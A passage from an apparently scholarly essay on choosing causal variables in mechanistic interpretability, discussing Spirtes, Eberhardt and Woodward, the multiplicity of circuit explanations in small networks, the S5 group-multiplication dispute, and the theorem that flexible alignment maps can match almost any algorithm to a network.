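If P1 is 2 and P2 is 3, then Q is 7 and R is 8. Moving the first particle to 0 lowers Q to 3 and R to 6. Lowering Q to 4 while keeping R at 8 requires moving the particles to 0 and 4. Again, changing one variable in either pair changes both variables in the other pair.

In this case almost everyone would call the positions the real variables, and Spirtes gives a physical reason. The particles are in different places, so changing Q instantly without changing R would require a signal faster than light. He says this reason does not apply to most subjects in which people look for causes, because inflation and GDP, or two traits of one person, do not occupy separate regions of space. Language models fall somewhere in between. Each activation has its own address in memory, but a direction that represents SUBJECT NUMBER usually involves many activations, and other directions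 involve the same ones.

Another reason to prefer the positions is statistical. If they vary independently and by the same amount, Q and R have a correlation of 0.8, although neither causes the other and nothing else causes both. Causal search methods commonly assume that causally unconnected variables are independent, so these methods would go wrong on Q and R. For Spirtes, the main drawback of the "wrong" variables is that they make causal inference much harder. But independence does not always identify the "right" ones. If the positions follow a normal distribution, P1 + P2 and P1 − P2 are also independent, and Spirtes notes that linear systems of this type always have infinitely many sets of independent variables.

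The ambiguity is worse when a researcher names only one variable. Spirtes takes two independent bits and a variable for whether they differ. Setting that variable could mean changing the first bit and keeping the second, or the reverse, and the variable's definition doesn't determine which. The verb example has the same ambiguity. If the other variable in the model is the number of the second noun, making the subject of "The key next to the counter" plural while holding that variable fixed gives "The keys next to the counter". If the other variable is whether the two nouns agree in number, holding it fixed gives "The keys next to the counters". A network whose verb choice doesn't depend on the second noun will favour "are" in both cases. A network whose choice is affected by attractors may not, and then the effect of SUBJECT NUMBER depends on which other variable the researcher included in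 the model.

Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends Spirtes's result to linear structural equation models in general, in which each variable is a weighted sum of other variables plus an outside influence. The algebra is short. Let x be the list of variables, with

x = Wx + e

where W contains the weights and e the outside influences. Mix the variables with any invertible matrix T, so that y = Tx. Then

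y = (TWT⁻¹)y + Te

which is an equation of the same kind (up to a rescaling that removes any dependence of a variable on itself).

The title refers to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green and somebody examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. "Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a date, but a speaker who starts with "grue" and "bleen" has to mention the date to define "green". B2 and D2 are related in the same way, since each is a comparison of B1 with the other.

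Eberhardt asks how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, could help in choosing between such sets of variables. Judging by the circuits, intervention seems to help less than one might hope. An experiment shows what followed an action, but describing the action as "changed B1 and nothing else" already uses the B circuit's variables. Spirtes makes a similar point about drugs. People often assume that a drug changes just one variable, but usually nobody knows this beforehand. A drug could well change total cholesterol without changing the difference between LDL and HDL.

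Simplicity is a better criterion for choosing between sets of variables. In another of Spirtes's examples, one variable causes a second but not the reverse. When he mixes them as he mixed the positions, each new variable depends on the other, so the single arrow becomes a loop. The B circuit is also simpler than the D circuit by number of arrows, with six rather than seven. But the chain also has six, and the D circuit has only five once the idle D1 is deleted, so a researcher who wants the simplest model must still decide how much detail it has to keep.

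### Woodward's criteria

The philosopher James Woodward thinks some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis, and he has proposed criteria for identifying the better ones. These criteria apply directly to the circuits.

One proposed constraint on the choice of variables is that interventions on them should be clear. Dong counts Woodward among its supporters. B1 and D1 both satisfy it, because forcing either of them to a value has exactly one result in its own circuit. As in the cholesterol example, the researcher still has to say which effect is of interest.

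Woodward also wants variables that one can change separately, so that each can take any of its values whatever the values of the rest. B1 and B2 meet this criterion, and so do D1 and D2, since the table of values shows all four combinations for each pair. A model containing B1, B2 and D2 together fails it, because any two of these variables determine the third. So the criterion rules out mixing the two vocabularies but doesn't help us choose between them. The same is true of any two such translations, since Geiger and colleagues prove that one can always set one translated variable and leave the others unchanged.

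Stability, meaning that a relation continues to hold when circumstances change, is a more useful criterion. If unit H1 in the small network sticks at 0, the network treats 1, 0 as a matching pair. The B circuit then needs a new function only for B1, whereas the D circuit needs new functions for both D1 and D2, because D2 makes its own comparison of the first pair. In a device with the D circuit's wiring, a fault in D1 would leave D2 unchanged, and the D circuit would be the more stable description. The system's structure therefore helps determine which variables are better, but only once somebody has decided which changes matter. A broken unit may be a poor choice of change for a trained network in which every variable depends on many units.

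Philosophers have argued most about the criterion of proportionality, which concerns how finely a variable should divide its cases. *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* illustrates it with a picture that weighs 32 pounds and falls off the wall. If the hook holds 20 pounds, "it weighed more than 20 pounds" explains the fall better than "it weighed 32 pounds", because a 25-pound picture would have fallen too. In Woodward's version, the right values depend on the effect being explained. If the effect is a network's choice between "is" and "are", and the network treats two keys and ten keys alike, the right values are "singular" and "plural". If the effect is whether the network goes on to write "both", two keys and ten keys need separate values.

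DiMarco explains that once the effect is settled, which level is most proportional is supposed to be an empirical question, not a pragmatic one. In the circuits, if the effect is C, the most proportional variable is D2, because it separates only the two cases that matter to C, while B1 and B2 together separate four. But D2 is the answer to the task, so using it to explain C amounts to saying "the output is 1 because the answer is 1", which explains almost nothing.

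Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, makes this kind of objection in general terms. She argues that Woodward's account of explanation either gives no reason to prefer high-level explanations to low-level ones or favours explanations so high-level that they are virtually vacuous. One of her cases is a pigeon that pecks at red things but would also have pecked if somebody had tickled it or offered it food. The proportional cause then seems to be "it saw red, or somebody tickled it, or somebody offered it food", which is a worse explanation than "it saw red". The objection looks right if proportionality is the only criterion. Limiting the alternatives to colours avoids the result, but proportionality does not itself require that limit.

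Even people who accept all of the criteria may find them hard to use. Greene (2020), in *Nomadic concepts, variable choice, and the social sciences*, argues that the criteria are difficult to apply in the social sciences, whose concepts are often contested. "Truthful" and "helpful" are more like those concepts than like B1.

### Causal feature learning

Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona take a different approach, which starts from raw measurements and derives the variables from them. In causal feature learning the researcher picks an input I, such as an image, and an outcome T. The method then puts two inputs i and i′ in the same group if they make no difference to the outcome:

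P(T | do(i)) = P(T | do(i′))

Here "do" marks an intervention. The groups are the values of the new variable, and nobody has to name them in advance.

Experiments on every possible input would take too long, so the method begins with a quicker grouping based on P(T | i), the probability of the outcome T among observed cases where the input happens to be i. For example, suppose the outcome is wet grass and the input is a barometer reading together with a sprinkler setting. When the sprinkler is off, wet grass is more common with a low reading than with a high one, so the observational grouping separates the two readings. But moving the barometer's needle by hand does not bring rain, so the causal grouping puts them together.

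According to the Causal Coarsening Theorem in Eberhardt's slides on the method, the causal groups result from merging observational ones, except in a set of cases with probability zero. The theorem assumes that the variables have finitely many values, that the outcome does not feed back into the input, and that hidden common causes meet a technical condition. A researcher can therefore learn the observational groups from existing data and use a few experiments to find out which to merge. According to the slides, Chalupka, Bischoff, Perona and Eberhardt found El Niño this way in 2016, starting from fine-grained climate data.

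The first stage is unnecessary for a network, because a researcher who types in a sentence is already setting the input from outside. Applied to the 16 inputs of the matching task, with C as the outcome, the method returns two groups of eight, which is D2 again. It cannot return B1, because 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 0, 1 both lead to C = 1 and so fall in the same group, although the first pair matches only in 1, 1, 0, 0. If the outcome is instead the second-layer unit that carries p, the method returns exactly B1. So the data determine the causal variable, but only after the researcher has chosen the outcome.

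A language model gives "are" a slightly different probability after almost every sentence. Grouping only sentences with identical probabilities would leave nearly every sentence in its own group, so the researcher would also have to set a tolerance or consider only which verb is more probable. Grouping by the more probable verb would reproduce SUBJECT NUMBER on sentences where the network makes no agreement errors. "The author near the senators" would join the plural group if "senators" made "are" the more probable verb.

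## Can conflicting explanations fit the same trained network?

The B circuit and the D circuit are exact translations of each other, so researchers who translate between them agree about every experiment. It would be more troubling if one trained network could fit several explanations that disagree but all pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for such cases in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by training networks small enough for a computer to check the candidate explanations one by one. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of criteria, by analogy with a parameter that statisticians can recover uniquely from data.

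### Two ways to search

Some researchers first look for a circuit, which is a subset of the network's units and connections that reproduces the behaviour when everything else is removed. They then work out what each unit in it computes. A circuit is perfect if it gives the right answer on every input. An interpretation of the circuit assigns a logic gate to each unit, and it is consistent if the gates turn the interpreted values in one layer into those in the next.

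Other researchers propose an algorithm first and then look for where the network implements it, as in distributed alignment search (DAS). They judge the match by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which measures how often the network and the algorithm give the same output after corresponding internal values in each are replaced with those from another input.

The main example uses XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit on its own and listed the consistent readings of each perfect circuit. For the algorithm-first search, they tried every assignment of units to the algorithm's intermediate steps and kept those with an IIA of 1. The table gives their counts for two networks of this size.

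| What they counted | Network in the main text | Network in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 85 | 59 |
| Consistent readings, all circuits together | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Algorithms with an IIA of 1 | 2 of the 2 they tried | 4 of the 56 they tried |
| Locations for those algorithms | 159 | 12 |

So in both networks the criteria left several circuits, several readings of a circuit, several algorithms and several locations for an algorithm.

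### One circuit, two readings

The appendix lists all 24 readings of one circuit in the second network. Two of them conflict over a pair of units in the first hidden layer, which I will call units 1 and 2.

Both readings build XOR from two simpler gates. NAND is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and NOR is 1 only if both inputs are 0. XOR is 1 exactly when NAND is 1 and NOR is 0. In the "NAND-first" reading, unit 1 computes NAND and unit 2 computes NOR. In the "NOR-first" reading, unit 1 computes NOR and unit 2 computes NAND.

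This is possible because each unit has three levels of activation, while a gate has only two values. Unit 1 is above 0.321 when both inputs are 0, below −0.003 when both are 1, and between those values when the inputs differ. It computes NAND if we count activations above −0.003 as 1 and the rest as 0, but NOR if we move the threshold to 0.321. Unit 2 behaves the same way, with thresholds at 0.230 and 0.693.

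| Inputs | Activation of unit 1 | NAND-first: units 1 and 2 | NOR-first: units 1 and 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Above 0.321 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | Between −0.003 and 0.321 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | Below −0.003 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both readings give the right output in every row, but they imply different results for an interchange intervention. With 0, 1 as the base and 0, 0 as the source, the intervention replaces unit 1's value in the base with its value in the source. Under the NAND-first reading, unit 1 stays at 1, so the output stays at 1. Under the NOR-first reading, unit 1 changes from 0 to 1 while NAND is still 1, so the output becomes 0.

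The consistency criterion cannot separate the two readings because it is checked only on the four ordinary inputs. IIA also tests swaps. In the appendix's algorithm-first search of the same network, all 12 locations that passed had NAND (or its negation, AND) in unit 2, and none had it in unit 1. This counts against the NAND-first reading, though the swaps were made in the whole network and the 24 readings are of a stripped-down circuit.

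### When do two explanations conflict?

Méloux and colleagues say that two explanations conflict if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Explanations of different behaviours or at different levels of detail do not conflict. For example, "the network uses the number of the subject" is compatible with "the network finds the head noun and then uses its number", because the second statement only adds a step.

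Their definition seems too broad. Two of the four algorithms that passed in the second network are

NAND(A, B) and OR(A, B)

not (AND(A, B) or NOR(A, B))

These two algorithms are, by an elementary rule of logic, the same formula with 0 and 1 exchanged in the intermediate steps, and the search found them in the same units. The other two are related in the same way, but they compute the answer and then check again that at least one input is 1. So the four algorithms reduce to one algorithm and a version of it with a redundant step.

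A narrower test would count two explanations as conflicting only if they predict different outputs for some intervention that both cover. The NAND-first and NOR-first readings conflict by this test, but the two formulas above do not. The totals in the table therefore overstate the number of rival explanations, although the table does not show by how much.

Explanations that place the same variable in different units are harder to classify. For the formula with NAND and OR, the search found OR in both unit 1 and the third unit of the same layer. Swapping either unit alone had the predicted effect, so both results are true of the network. They would conflict only if each explanation also included the claim that the units it leaves out don't matter, and then both would be false. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest requiring researchers to give a causal justification for whatever an explanation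 excludes.

### Larger networks, more tasks, stricter criteria

The number of explanations rose steeply with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings went from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of locations from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one location for exactly one algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

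When one network was trained on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations instead fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and did not change significantly after that. The researchers had expected a fall because they thought a network with more to do would use its units more efficiently.

Stricter training did less to reduce the number of competing explanations. Networks trained to a very low error had somewhat fewer algorithms with an IIA of 1, but no fewer locations per algorithm. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of readings per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Preferring the simplest circuit doesn't narrow the explanations to one either, since the circuit with 24 readings was among the 12 sparsest of the 59.

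Interventions appear to rule out more explanations. In the basic set-up, a network had on average 107,000 circuit readings but only 9.86 locations, spread over 2.70 algorithms. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the algorithm-first search considered only formulas made of AND, OR and negation, while the circuit readings could use any gate. But the NAND-first reading shows how a swap can rule out an explanation that fits every ordinary input.

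### Do tiny networks exaggerate the problem?

One objection is that XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation can easily fit them all by luck. A language model accepts an unlimited number of sentences, any of which could expose a mistaken explanation.

The increase in the number of explanations with network size does not answer this objection, because the larger networks had more units for the same four inputs and therefore more spare capacity. Language models have more units but must also compute far more, and the experiment with several gates suggests that having more to compute reduces the number of explanations. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a gate, which suggests that the criteria may be easy to meet when the task is this small.

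They also tried a harder task, training a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It had 784 inputs, two layers of 128 units, three layers of three units and one output. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the small part at the end. Each can be joined to any valid circuit for the first part, and the whole first part is one such circuit, so the full network has at least 3,209. This shows that many circuits can be equally valid even with natural data. It provides little evidence about wide layers, because the part they searched was again only three units wide.

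The objection is therefore a good reason not to assume that the same numbers apply to language models. It doesn't show that language models have unique explanations, and Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scales should demonstrate why. One can also reply that an explanation has to be useful but doesn't have to be unique. Researchers studying somewhat larger networks have already arrived at incompatible explanations without setting out to find them.

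### Representations or cosets?

There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call this set S5 and the operation multiplication. A network that learns this operation receives two rearrangements, a and b, and must output their product ab, so it has 14,400 possible inputs instead of four.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained such networks with representations. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to every rearrangement a, in such a way that multiplying the matrices corresponds to multiplying the rearrangements. In their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives each candidate answer c the score

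tr ρ(abc⁻¹)

where the trace, tr, is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. The score is highest when c is ab. Their evidence was extensive. The traces of just two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores, and deleting the rest did not change its loss. The lookup tables could have needed 120 dimensions and used only 17, which is the number of entries in the matrices of those two representations.

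Later that year, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that a typical neuron's input from a was almost constant within each coset of some subgroup, and so was its input from b. A typical coset here is the set of all rearrangements that put a particular object in a particular place. The two inputs cancel when the product ab is in a certain coset. If they don't cancel, the neuron may fire, which rules that coset out. Enough of these neurons together identify the product, so the network doesn't need to multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for a representation whose matrices are the single numbers 1 and −1.

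Such different algorithms can fit the same data because, for the more important of the two representations, both rank the candidate answers in the same order. Suppose the product ab is the order 2 1 3 4 5 and a candidate c is 2 1 3 5 4. They agree in three places, so they share three cosets. The trace for this representation is the number of objects that a rearrangement leaves in place, minus one, so for abc⁻¹ it is 3 − 1, or 2. The correct answer shares five cosets with ab and gives a trace of 4. Because the trace is always one less than the number of shared cosets, a match between the output scores and the traces cannot show which account is correct.

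Stander and colleagues therefore ran interventions on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of the inputs from both a and b left accuracy at 100%, and reversing only one of them reduced it to 0%, as expected if cancellation is what matters. They also replaced the ReLU in each neuron with a function that makes negative totals positive. The loss fell, and they argue that the matrix account does not predict this.

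### What settled the dispute

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both earlier groups had missed. In the main example, a representation assigns each rearrangement of the five objects a matrix that permutes five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A neuron's input depends on where one of these vectors ends up, so it is a weighted sum of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. The input is also constant on cosets, because it is the same for all rearrangements that send the vector to the same place. Both groups had described single neurons correctly but lacked a precise account of how the neurons work together.

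The new account also solved an old puzzle about why networks learn one representation of S5 much more often than another, even though both use matrices with four rows. The common one needs a set of 5 vectors and the rare one needs 10. A full circuit has a neuron for every pair of vectors, so the common representation needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100.

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by turning them into proofs about the network's accuracy. A program takes the network's weights and an explanation, and builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It then calculates the margin by which the right answer wins in the idealised network, and how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. The real network must be right on any input where the margin is larger than the possible difference, so the share of such inputs is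 a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. A good explanation should make this calculation faster than trying every input.

They tested 100 networks trained on S5. Measuring a network's accuracy by trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average, while computing a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the new explanation took 0.75 seconds. That minimum was at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The minimum from the coset explanation was 0% for every network. They also could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix explanation, which treats the step that multiplies the matrices as a black box.

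They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true, and got qualitatively similar results. The interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, but passing them was weak evidence for it.

This settled part of the dispute. The proofs strongly support the new explanation where they succeed, but they guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks. Wu and colleagues say they understand only roughly half of the networks they examined, though in many of the others they could identify a departure from their explanation, such as missing pairs of vectors. They also caution that a failed proof is not strong evidence against an explanation, because whoever translates the informal explanation into a program may do so too pessimistically. The test therefore also depends on the researcher's judgement, though that judgement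 can't produce a false guarantee.

Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, have since shown that part of the explanation can be computed before training. They use the symmetry of the multiplication table to derive the subspace in which a network's lookup tables should end up. For S5, this subspace has 16 of the 120 possible dimensions, and the theory leaves two candidates for it. In 20 ordinary training runs, a median of 90.5% of the lookup tables' squared size lay in the predicted subspace, compared with 13.3% at random, and all 20 runs settled in the same candidate subspace. When they confined the lookup tables to this subspace from the start, the median network generalised after 150 steps instead of 64,050.

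This is good evidence that the subspace is not an artefact of how researchers look at the finished network. But eight of the 20 runs generalised with only 0.33 to 0.58 of their squared size in the subspace, so the fit is looser than the median suggests. The subspace also does not determine the algorithm. The matrix entries of one representation span it, and the full coset construction contains it, so a network could use it in either way. The derivation also needs an exact symmetry, and the task of choosing between "is" and "are" does not obviously have one.

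### When are two interpretations the same?

The number of rival explanations depends on when two explanations count as the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Two interpretations can therefore fit the same network without being equivalent. For example, Wu and colleagues found both the matrix and coset properties in every network they examined, but they also describe functions with only one, so the properties are different.

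Whether conflicting explanations can fit the same network depends on how much detail an interpretation includes and which alignment maps the researcher permits. An interpretation as coarse as "gives the right verb" fits every accurate network, but a complete list of weights fits only one. Sun and Toneva argue that a definition that ignored the level of detail would be useless. Circuits B and D are equivalent if we permit every invertible translation. They differ if we permit only groupings of units, because the network with hand-written weights fits B and not D.

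Nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence by sampling. They make variants of each of two networks by altering components that do not matter to the behaviour. They then ask whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variant more closely than those of the other network, where "resemble" means that a linear map can turn one set into the other. With s for the number of times its own variant is closer, out of 2n comparisons, the score is

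1 − |s/n − 1|

The score is 0 if a network's own variant is closer in all 20 comparisons, and 1 if it is closer in 10, in which case the two networks are indistinguishable.

They first tried this on six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 networks per algorithm. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the list, and 0.01 between those four and the two that count. The score can therefore distinguish a variation on one method from a different method.

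They then studied how language models complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in two GPT-2 models and a different one across the Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two of the Pythia models scored unexpectedly high when compared with a GPT-2 model.

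These results suggest that researchers can measure whether language models share an explanation, but they do not show that each model has only one. To make the variants, Sun and Toneva altered components outside the circuits reported in the earlier studies, so they had to assume that those circuits were right. If a language model has several valid circuits for a task, as the XOR networks do, choosing a different circuit would give different variants and possibly a different score.

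## Can any algorithm be matched to any network?

Each of the two XOR networks matched more than one algorithm, even though Méloux and colleagues let a variable correspond only to units of the network. Many researchers also allow rotations of the network's activations, and the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map. If researchers allow every such map, almost any algorithm can be matched to almost any network. Philosophers faced a similar problem decades ago, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation.

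### Rocks that compute

On one early account, an object carries out a computation if somebody can map its physical states to the computation's states so that the two sequences match. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that this makes computation trivial, because any physical system counts as carrying out any computation if the mapping is free enough.

A rock warming in the sun can be matched to a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock gets slightly warmer every minute, so it is never in the same state twice. If we call its states in the first and third minutes "A" and those in the second and fourth "B", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, as the machine does. With enough minutes and different labels, it would go through the steps of a chess program.

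David Chalmers replied that the mapping has to account for the object's parts and for what the object would have done in other circumstances. In his version, which Geiger and colleagues summarise, the state of a computation is a list of components instead of a single label. Each component must correspond to a part of the object, and the causal relations among the parts must have the same structure as the computation. The labels on the rock fail this test because they cover only what happened in those four minutes and don't specify what the rock would have done if it had started in state B.

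Researchers who use causal abstraction already follow Chalmers's advice by giving each high-level variable its own coordinates and testing a counterfactual with every interchange intervention. Sutter, Minder and colleagues nevertheless prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under conditions most networks roughly meet, a network that solves a task can be matched to every algorithm for that task if every invertible alignment map is allowed. Geiger and colleagues regard this as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's, because it plausibly applies to all the causal accounts of computation that philosophers had proposed in reply to those two.

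### What the theorem assumes

"Every algorithm" here means every algorithm that gives the same answers as the network, whatever variables it uses on the way. The interventions are interchange interventions, including those that swap in a value which itself resulted from an earlier swap. The theorem has five assumptions:

- One could write the possible inputs in a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts.
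- Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer, so the network loses no information about its input.
- Whichever layer we start from, every possible answer has some setting of the activations that produces it.
- The network is large enough to provide one unit for each variable of the algorithm, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
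- The network solves the task.

A language model comes close to meeting the first four assumptions. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second with probability 1, as long as its numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail because some language models have tokens that are never the most probable output, but this seems to be rare. The last assumption excludes untrained networks, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the experimental results in those networks.

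### How the proof builds the map

The proof constructs an alignment map directly. In a simplified version of the construction, a researcher wants one coordinate to stand for SUBJECT NUMBER and keeps one other coordinate as the remainder.

1. Give every sentence its own code number, and choose the map so that both coordinates equal that number. If "The key next to the counter" has the code 1, its activations become (1, 1). If "The keys next to the counter" has the code 2, its activations become (2, 2). There are more than enough real numbers for every sentence to have its own.
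2. Read SUBJECT NUMBER off the first coordinate with a lookup table, in which 1 means "singular" and 2 means "plural".
3. Swap the first coordinate from "keys" into "key". The result is (2, 1), which is not the code of any sentence, so the map is still free to assign it to any activations that are not yet in use.
4. Ask the high-level model what should happen after this swap. It predicts "are". Find unused activations from which the rest of the network produces "are", and let (2, 1) stand for them.
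5. Do the same for every other combination. Activations that clearly lead to "are" are surrounded by a whole region of others that do too, so the supply never runs out and no two combinations have to share.

If the algorithm has variables in several layers, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer, and the spare coordinate carries the information forward.

A different algorithm computes SUBJECT NUMBER but never uses it, like D1 in the D circuit. It computes the verb directly from the sentence, so it predicts that the swap will leave "is" unchanged. To match it, we only have to let (2, 1) stand for activations that lead to "is". Both algorithms then have an IIA of 1 for the same network, although they have opposite implications about whether SUBJECT NUMBER controls the verb.

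This works because the first coordinate contains the entire sentence, not just the number of its subject. The map can therefore compute the algorithm's answer and set the activations to produce it. The later layers only have to turn those activations into a verb. In effect, the map runs the algorithm, and the network could have solved the task in a quite different way.

### Learning the maps

Even if a map exists in theory, it may be impossible to find. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map and measured IIA on held-out examples. The identity map leaves the activations unchanged, so each variable has to correspond to a set of units. The linear map is a rotation, with or without a reflection, as in DAS. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network, whose steps can be undone exactly, and they varied its size.

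The first test used the matching task from the original DAS experiments. With rotations, the IIA of the algorithm with one variable for each pair again fell sharply in the third layer. When a non-linear map, a reversible network of ten layers, replaced the rotations, the IIA was close to 1 in every layer. A researcher who used only rotations might conclude that the network no longer represents the two comparisons by the third layer, but the non-linear map recovers both there.

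In untrained networks with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer, even though these networks cannot do the task and guessing gives about 50%. IIA can still be high because it depends only on the outputs after a swap, and a flexible map can be fitted to produce activations that lead to the predicted output.

The algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object was an exception. Its IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. When Sutter and colleagues trained the reversible network on 1,280,000 examples, it could not get above 55% even on those examples. When they trained it on only 1,000, it got above 99% on them. The reversible network therefore seems to have been too small to fit the complicated function that the proof describes.

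They also checked whether the trained network had lost the identity of the first object. Strictly speaking it had not, since no two of 1,280,000 random inputs produced the same activations. But the network had pushed some inputs very close together. In the third layer, the closest two inputs that disagreed on at least one comparison were roughly 45 times as far apart as the closest two that agreed on both, compared with about twice as far apart before the first layer. The ratio is approximate because the distances varied a lot between samples.

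Sutter and colleagues treat this as a limit on the map's capacity, but it is also informative about the network. To solve the task, a network needs to represent whether the objects match, but it doesn't need to retain what they were. This network had retained almost no information about what they were, which may be why an algorithm that depends on that information was hard to match. The same algorithm had matched somewhat better during the first half of training, particularly in the third layer, which fits this explanation.

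### A network with a known algorithm

In most experiments nobody knows which algorithm the network uses, so a high IIA could be a discovery or an artefact. Sutter and colleagues avoided this by training networks to use a particular algorithm. The task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the second pair matches and at least one of the others does. One algorithm, "and-or-and", first checks whether pairs 1 and 2 both match and whether pairs 2 and 3 both match, then whether either is true. Another, "and-or", first checks whether pair 2 matches and whether at least one of pairs 1 and 3 does, then whether both are true. The two algorithms always give the same answer, but they have different intermediate variables and so predict different results for some swaps.

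The researchers trained some networks to hold the variables of "and-or-and" in designated units of the second layer, and others to hold the variables of "and-or" there. They then tested both algorithms on both kinds of network.

| Algorithm the network learned | Algorithm tested | IIA with a rotation | IIA with a reversible network |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-or-and | And-or-and | About 1 | About 1 |
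| And-or-and | And-or | About 0.75 | Close to 1 |
| And-or | And-or | About 1 | About 1 |
| And-or | And-or-and | About 0.65 | About 1 |

Of these results, this one most weakens the case for flexible maps. Rotations identified the right algorithm in both cases, but with reversible networks the wrong algorithm scored nearly as high as the right one. The result also gives some support to rotations, although training had placed each variable in its own units in the networks tested, which makes the variables easy for a rotation to find.

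### Language models that cannot do the task

For a more realistic test, Sutter and colleagues used sentences like the one about John, Mary and the drink, which a language model should complete with the recipient's name. Their algorithm has one variable, whether the giver is named first or second, and it outputs the other person's name. They tested four Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters (weights), intervening in the middle layer.

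Only the two larger models learned the task. The algorithm nevertheless matched untrained models of all four sizes perfectly when the map was non-linear. It also matched the two smaller models after full training, though less well than before training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training the activations of small models may come to point in similar directions, which would make it harder for the map to extract the relevant information.

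They also followed the largest model through training. It begins to get the answers right at around step 3,000.

| Map | Match with the algorithm during training |
|---|---|
| Reversible network, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, even before training |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | Nearly perfect at most stages, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only after some training |
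| Rotation | Rises with the model's own accuracy and approaches a perfect match at the end |

So the map needed for a perfect match becomes simpler as the model learns. The largest map gives an IIA close to 1 both before and after the model learns, so that score cannot be evidence of learning. But the size of the smallest map that works changes because the network changes. This size, rather than the IIA alone, is probably what researchers could discover here.

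The pattern did not always hold. In five further training runs of the 410-million-parameter model, one model never learned the task, and another learned it but could not be matched well even with a non-linear map. Sutter and colleagues suspect they had not trained that map well enough. For the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the error barely changed between steps 4,000 and 6,000 of training the map and then suddenly dropped, so a researcher who stopped at step 5,000 would have reported that the algorithm did not match.

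### Would the map work on new names?

An obvious objection to the theorem is that it proves too little, because a map built from a complete list of inputs, with a separate decision for each combination, is a lookup table. Sutter and colleagues themselves call this extreme overfitting, and their proof does not imply that anyone could learn such a map from limited data or that it would work on inputs it was not built for.

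Their experiments partly support this reply. In the main tests on language models, the test sentences were new but the names in them were not, and these tests failed to distinguish the trained model, which had learned the task, from the untrained one, which had not. When they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, they could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained 410-million-parameter model. They could still match it to the trained model, perfectly with the non-linear map and reasonably well with the rotation.

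But testing on new inputs does not always reveal a bad match. In the experiment with three pairs of objects, the researchers tested the maps on fresh examples, and the wrong algorithm still scored close to 1. The reversible network had apparently learned a general way of converting one set of intermediate variables into the other, which is not overfitting in the usual sense. Geiger and colleagues write that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn the maps, which is true for the algorithm that uses the identity of the first object but not for most of the others.

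Geiger and colleagues also give a more radical reply, in which they accept the theorem's conclusion. In their minimal sense of "implement", the one in which the D circuit implements the B circuit, a network implements every algorithm that some invertible map matches to it. A researcher who had the map could make the network behave as the algorithm predicts under every intervention, and someone who thinks causal explanation is about control has no reason to ask for more. The proof could even serve as a recipe for controlling a network. Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to older results showing that any agent that behaves successfully in a certain way must have a corresponding internal structure.

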